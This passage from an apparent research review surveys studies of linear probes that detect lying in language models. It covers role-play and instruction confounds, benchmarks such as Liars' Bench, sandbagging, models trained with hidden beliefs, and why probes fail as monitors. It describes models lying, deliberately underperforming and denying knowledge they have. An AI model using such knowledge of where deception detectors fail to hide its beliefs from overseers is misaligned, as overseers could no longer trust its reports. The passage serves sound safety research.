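Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, not the content of the answer. The figures are weak evidence that the probes detect intent. Each statement appears in both classes, so changing the statements should matter little whatever the probe has learned from the instructions, which could be intent, the role or the word "deceptive". The figures do show that a probe's performance depends heavily on the sentence or two someone wrote to describe dishonesty.

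They also wrote instructions for particular types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Instructions used to train the probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.689 | – |
| Best single pair for all datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type of deception for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing how all of them scored on it. Some of the gain is therefore luck, but probably not most of it. When they picked the best probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. In another test, on artificial data for 16 types of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with three expected by chance.

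In one of their examples, a prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the dataset with such questions, its AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

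### Separating truth from obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on models playing 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the ordinary version of the test, the false answers follow a prompt that sets up the character, and the true answers follow a prompt for a helpful assistant. The prompt alone therefore reveals the label. In a stricter version, the researchers inserted both answers after the character's prompt.

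They also made a dataset in which the correct answer disobeys an instruction about format. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
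| Stories about honest and deceptive characters | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski's training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The 0.170 means that the probe trained on instructions usually ranked the correct answer as the more dishonest one. We would expect this if the probe had learned to detect disobedience from true statements that followed a deceptive instruction.

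Removing one cue from the training data can leave another. The fourth probe was trained on DolusChat, a dataset in which the true and false answers follow the same prompt, and its AUC hardly changed in the stricter test. But the prompt in DolusChat supplies the facts, so a lie always contradicts the prompt. That may be why this probe did worst when the correct answer broke an instruction.

For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that truth and obedience indicated opposite labels. This makes the perfect score in the last column unsurprising, so the 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. Other cues probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the format test and two similar ones, but its AUC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

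In the extreme case, truth always coincides with another property in the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game in which a model is supposed to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true value is therefore the answer the game requires in every conversation with an ally and in none with a rival. A probe trained to read the true value from conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

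A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still readable, though perhaps only because the prompt had stated it. This probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two properties. An auditor who saw only the earlier score might think the model had learned to hide the truth.

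### From one type of lie to another

Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, allows researchers to test probes on several types of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), the researchers trained probes on standard examples plus 1,000 from DolusChat, then tested them on lies by the model Mistral Small. The table gives AUCs for an ordinary linear probe at two depths, and for a probe trained on the same type of lie as it was tested on:

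| The model lies by | 20% of the way through | 66% of the way through | Trained on this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing itself, for example as human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to one | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations contain information that separates the classes, but not that this information is about lying, since these probes could learn the quirks of each dataset. They also had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive. More varied training didn't solve the problem, as probes trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations weren't the best on any of the four datasets.

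Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a denial of dangerous knowledge as the reverse of an ordinary lie, but a simpler explanation is that the probe learned to treat "I don't know" as honest. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset are statements that it doesn't know the answer. A rule that flags every such statement has an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A probe that treated those statements as honest would therefore have an AUC of about 0.084, even if the model represented nothing in reverse. The reversal also depends on the layer. A probe at layer 20 of Llama had an AUC of 0.12, but one trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked these lies well.

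To rule out differences in wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that consisted of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama. They tested directions calculated by subtracting the model's average activations when role-playing honest characters from those when role-playing deceptive ones. For three of the four models, the best of these directions had done better across the whole benchmark than probes trained on a single dataset. On the identical sentences, their main directions did no better than random ones for Llama and Qwen, and only about as well as the best random ones for Gemma, but one did clearly better for Mistral.

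Another of their directions came from comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated the lies from the honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. This is a much better test than the usual ones, but the lies and the honest denials still answer different questions, so topic or difficulty could explain some of the separation. The direction should also indicate only whether the model knows the answer. That identifies a lie in this test because every reply is a denial, but it would not detect deception in general.

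Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked which parts of the activations carry over to new types of lie. They trained probes for a small Llama model on role-play stories and tested them on false reports about insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. First they found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, known as principal components. Then they trained probes on selected components only:

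| What the probe could read | Insider trading, AUC | Sandbagging, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using the test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The result in the last row required only about 15 components, so a small part of the activations was enough for a probe trained on stories to work on other lies. This result is an upper limit, because nobody has the labels in a real application. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

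The language model chose components without using the test data. It read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast and rated how general it seemed, much as people judged features in SHIFT. Its choices closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The study covers one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars didn't remove the chosen components to test whether they represent what the descriptions suggest.

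### Queries with misleading words

Few datasets contain dozens of identical replies with different labels. A more widely applicable check is to write inputs whose words suggest the wrong label, then test both the probe and a simple text-only classifier on them. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for probes that predict whether a user's request to an AI system needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world.

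The misleading queries involve no lying. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the query. The table gives the share of queries for which a classifier got all three answers right, where random guessing would give 12.5%:

| Classifier | 920 ordinary queries | 220 misleading queries |
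|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |

Word counts alone score 83.3% on the ordinary queries, so individual words are largely enough to predict the labels there, and the probe's 94.0% on its own is weak evidence that it detects anything more abstract. On the misleading queries, the probe's lead over the word counts doubled from about 11 points to 22, which supports the view that it uses something beyond individual words. But its score also fell by a third, so it probably relies on surface cues too.

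The results are weaker when the questions are considered separately. The probe did best on whether a request changes anything, scoring 97.3% on the 73 queries designed to mislead about that, but the researchers had labelled this property by the literal verbs in the query, so a classifier could do well by finding the verb. On the queries designed to mislead about outside information, the probe scored 72.7%, compared with 61.0% for word counts. On those about processing, it scored 67.1%, compared with 44.3%. Language models wrote and screened the misleading queries, so part of the drop may also come from ambiguous ones. Human scores on the same queries would help show whether it does.

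A similar test for deception probes could include honest answers about fraud and lies in bland language. It is also possible to remove some giveaways from the training data. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, propose a method for building datasets about a concept, such as ambition:

1. Collect sentences from old books as templates, without any concept in mind.
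2. Have a language model write two new texts with the structure of each template, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Have a language model label all the texts again, using instructions that people have checked against at least 360 hand-labelled examples.
4. Keep only the pairs whose two texts get opposite labels.

The pairs prevent sentence structure from revealing the label, but the vocabulary can still reveal it. In one pair, the ambitious text describes somebody aiming for a million followers, and the other describes somebody who needs followers to see something. Abdelwahab and colleagues also train probes on shuffled labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, and expect accuracy to fall. That control can't detect whether vocabulary reveals the label, because shuffling also breaks the link between telltale words and the label. A baseline trained on word counts would be more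 informative.

### What makes an answer a lie?

Every AUC for a deception probe depends on whether people labelled the answers correctly. People can label photos of cows and camels by looking at them, but to label a false answer as a lie, they need to know that the model believes it is false. Deception in the stricter sense also requires the model to be trying to make somebody else believe the answer.

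Researchers usually infer the belief from what the model says elsewhere. For one part of Liars' Bench, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes it, a reply is a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give several reasons why such inferences can fail:

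- The model may have a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no aim of misleading Alice.
- It may be playing a part. Asked by "the President" about a security breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in the role of a guard, but it also described the guard's posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction.
- The prompt may change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, the researchers found it very hard to make it say otherwise.

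A wrong answer to a dangerous question is not always clearly deceptive. In an early version of the Liars' Bench questions, a user said that the correct answer would help to make a bioweapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which is hard to call an attempt to trick the user.

These doubts also affect the results with characters. When the model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an assistant. They justify this on safety grounds, since the user sees the same falsehood either way. But if a probe is supposed to detect an intention to deceive, it may be correct for it not to flag obvious role-play.

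Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models with hidden beliefs that show up in their written reasoning. One believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On these models, the probes and a method based on the probabilities of the model's answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. They had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models were prompted to lie.

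A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favours it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify what the tested model believed. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to avoid. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that can be detected in some other way.

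### Why use them anyway?

Probes take little compute, since they need not much more than one multiplication and sum over activations the model has already computed. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, writes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that the main alternative is to have another AI read the model's output. That AI must be capable and trustworthy, and it can't see knowledge the model never expresses. A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude with the model it monitors. FAR.AI accepts that probes may generalise less well than a language model with broad knowledge.

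Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one of several auditing tools, even if it responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and a probe catches 73% of them while flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 107 answers, including 7 deceptive ones. Most of the flags would be false alarms, but an auditor would have 107 answers to read instead of 10,000.

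This calculation assumes that the lies and the honest answers resemble the ones used to test the probe. Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, and each of the six detectors they compared this way missed more than half of the lies on every model. Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and to test their probes on examples of it.

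The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues consider this far from achievable. It would require treating the lack of a flag as evidence of honesty, which we can't do with a probe that scores false denials of dangerous knowledge as more honest than the truth.
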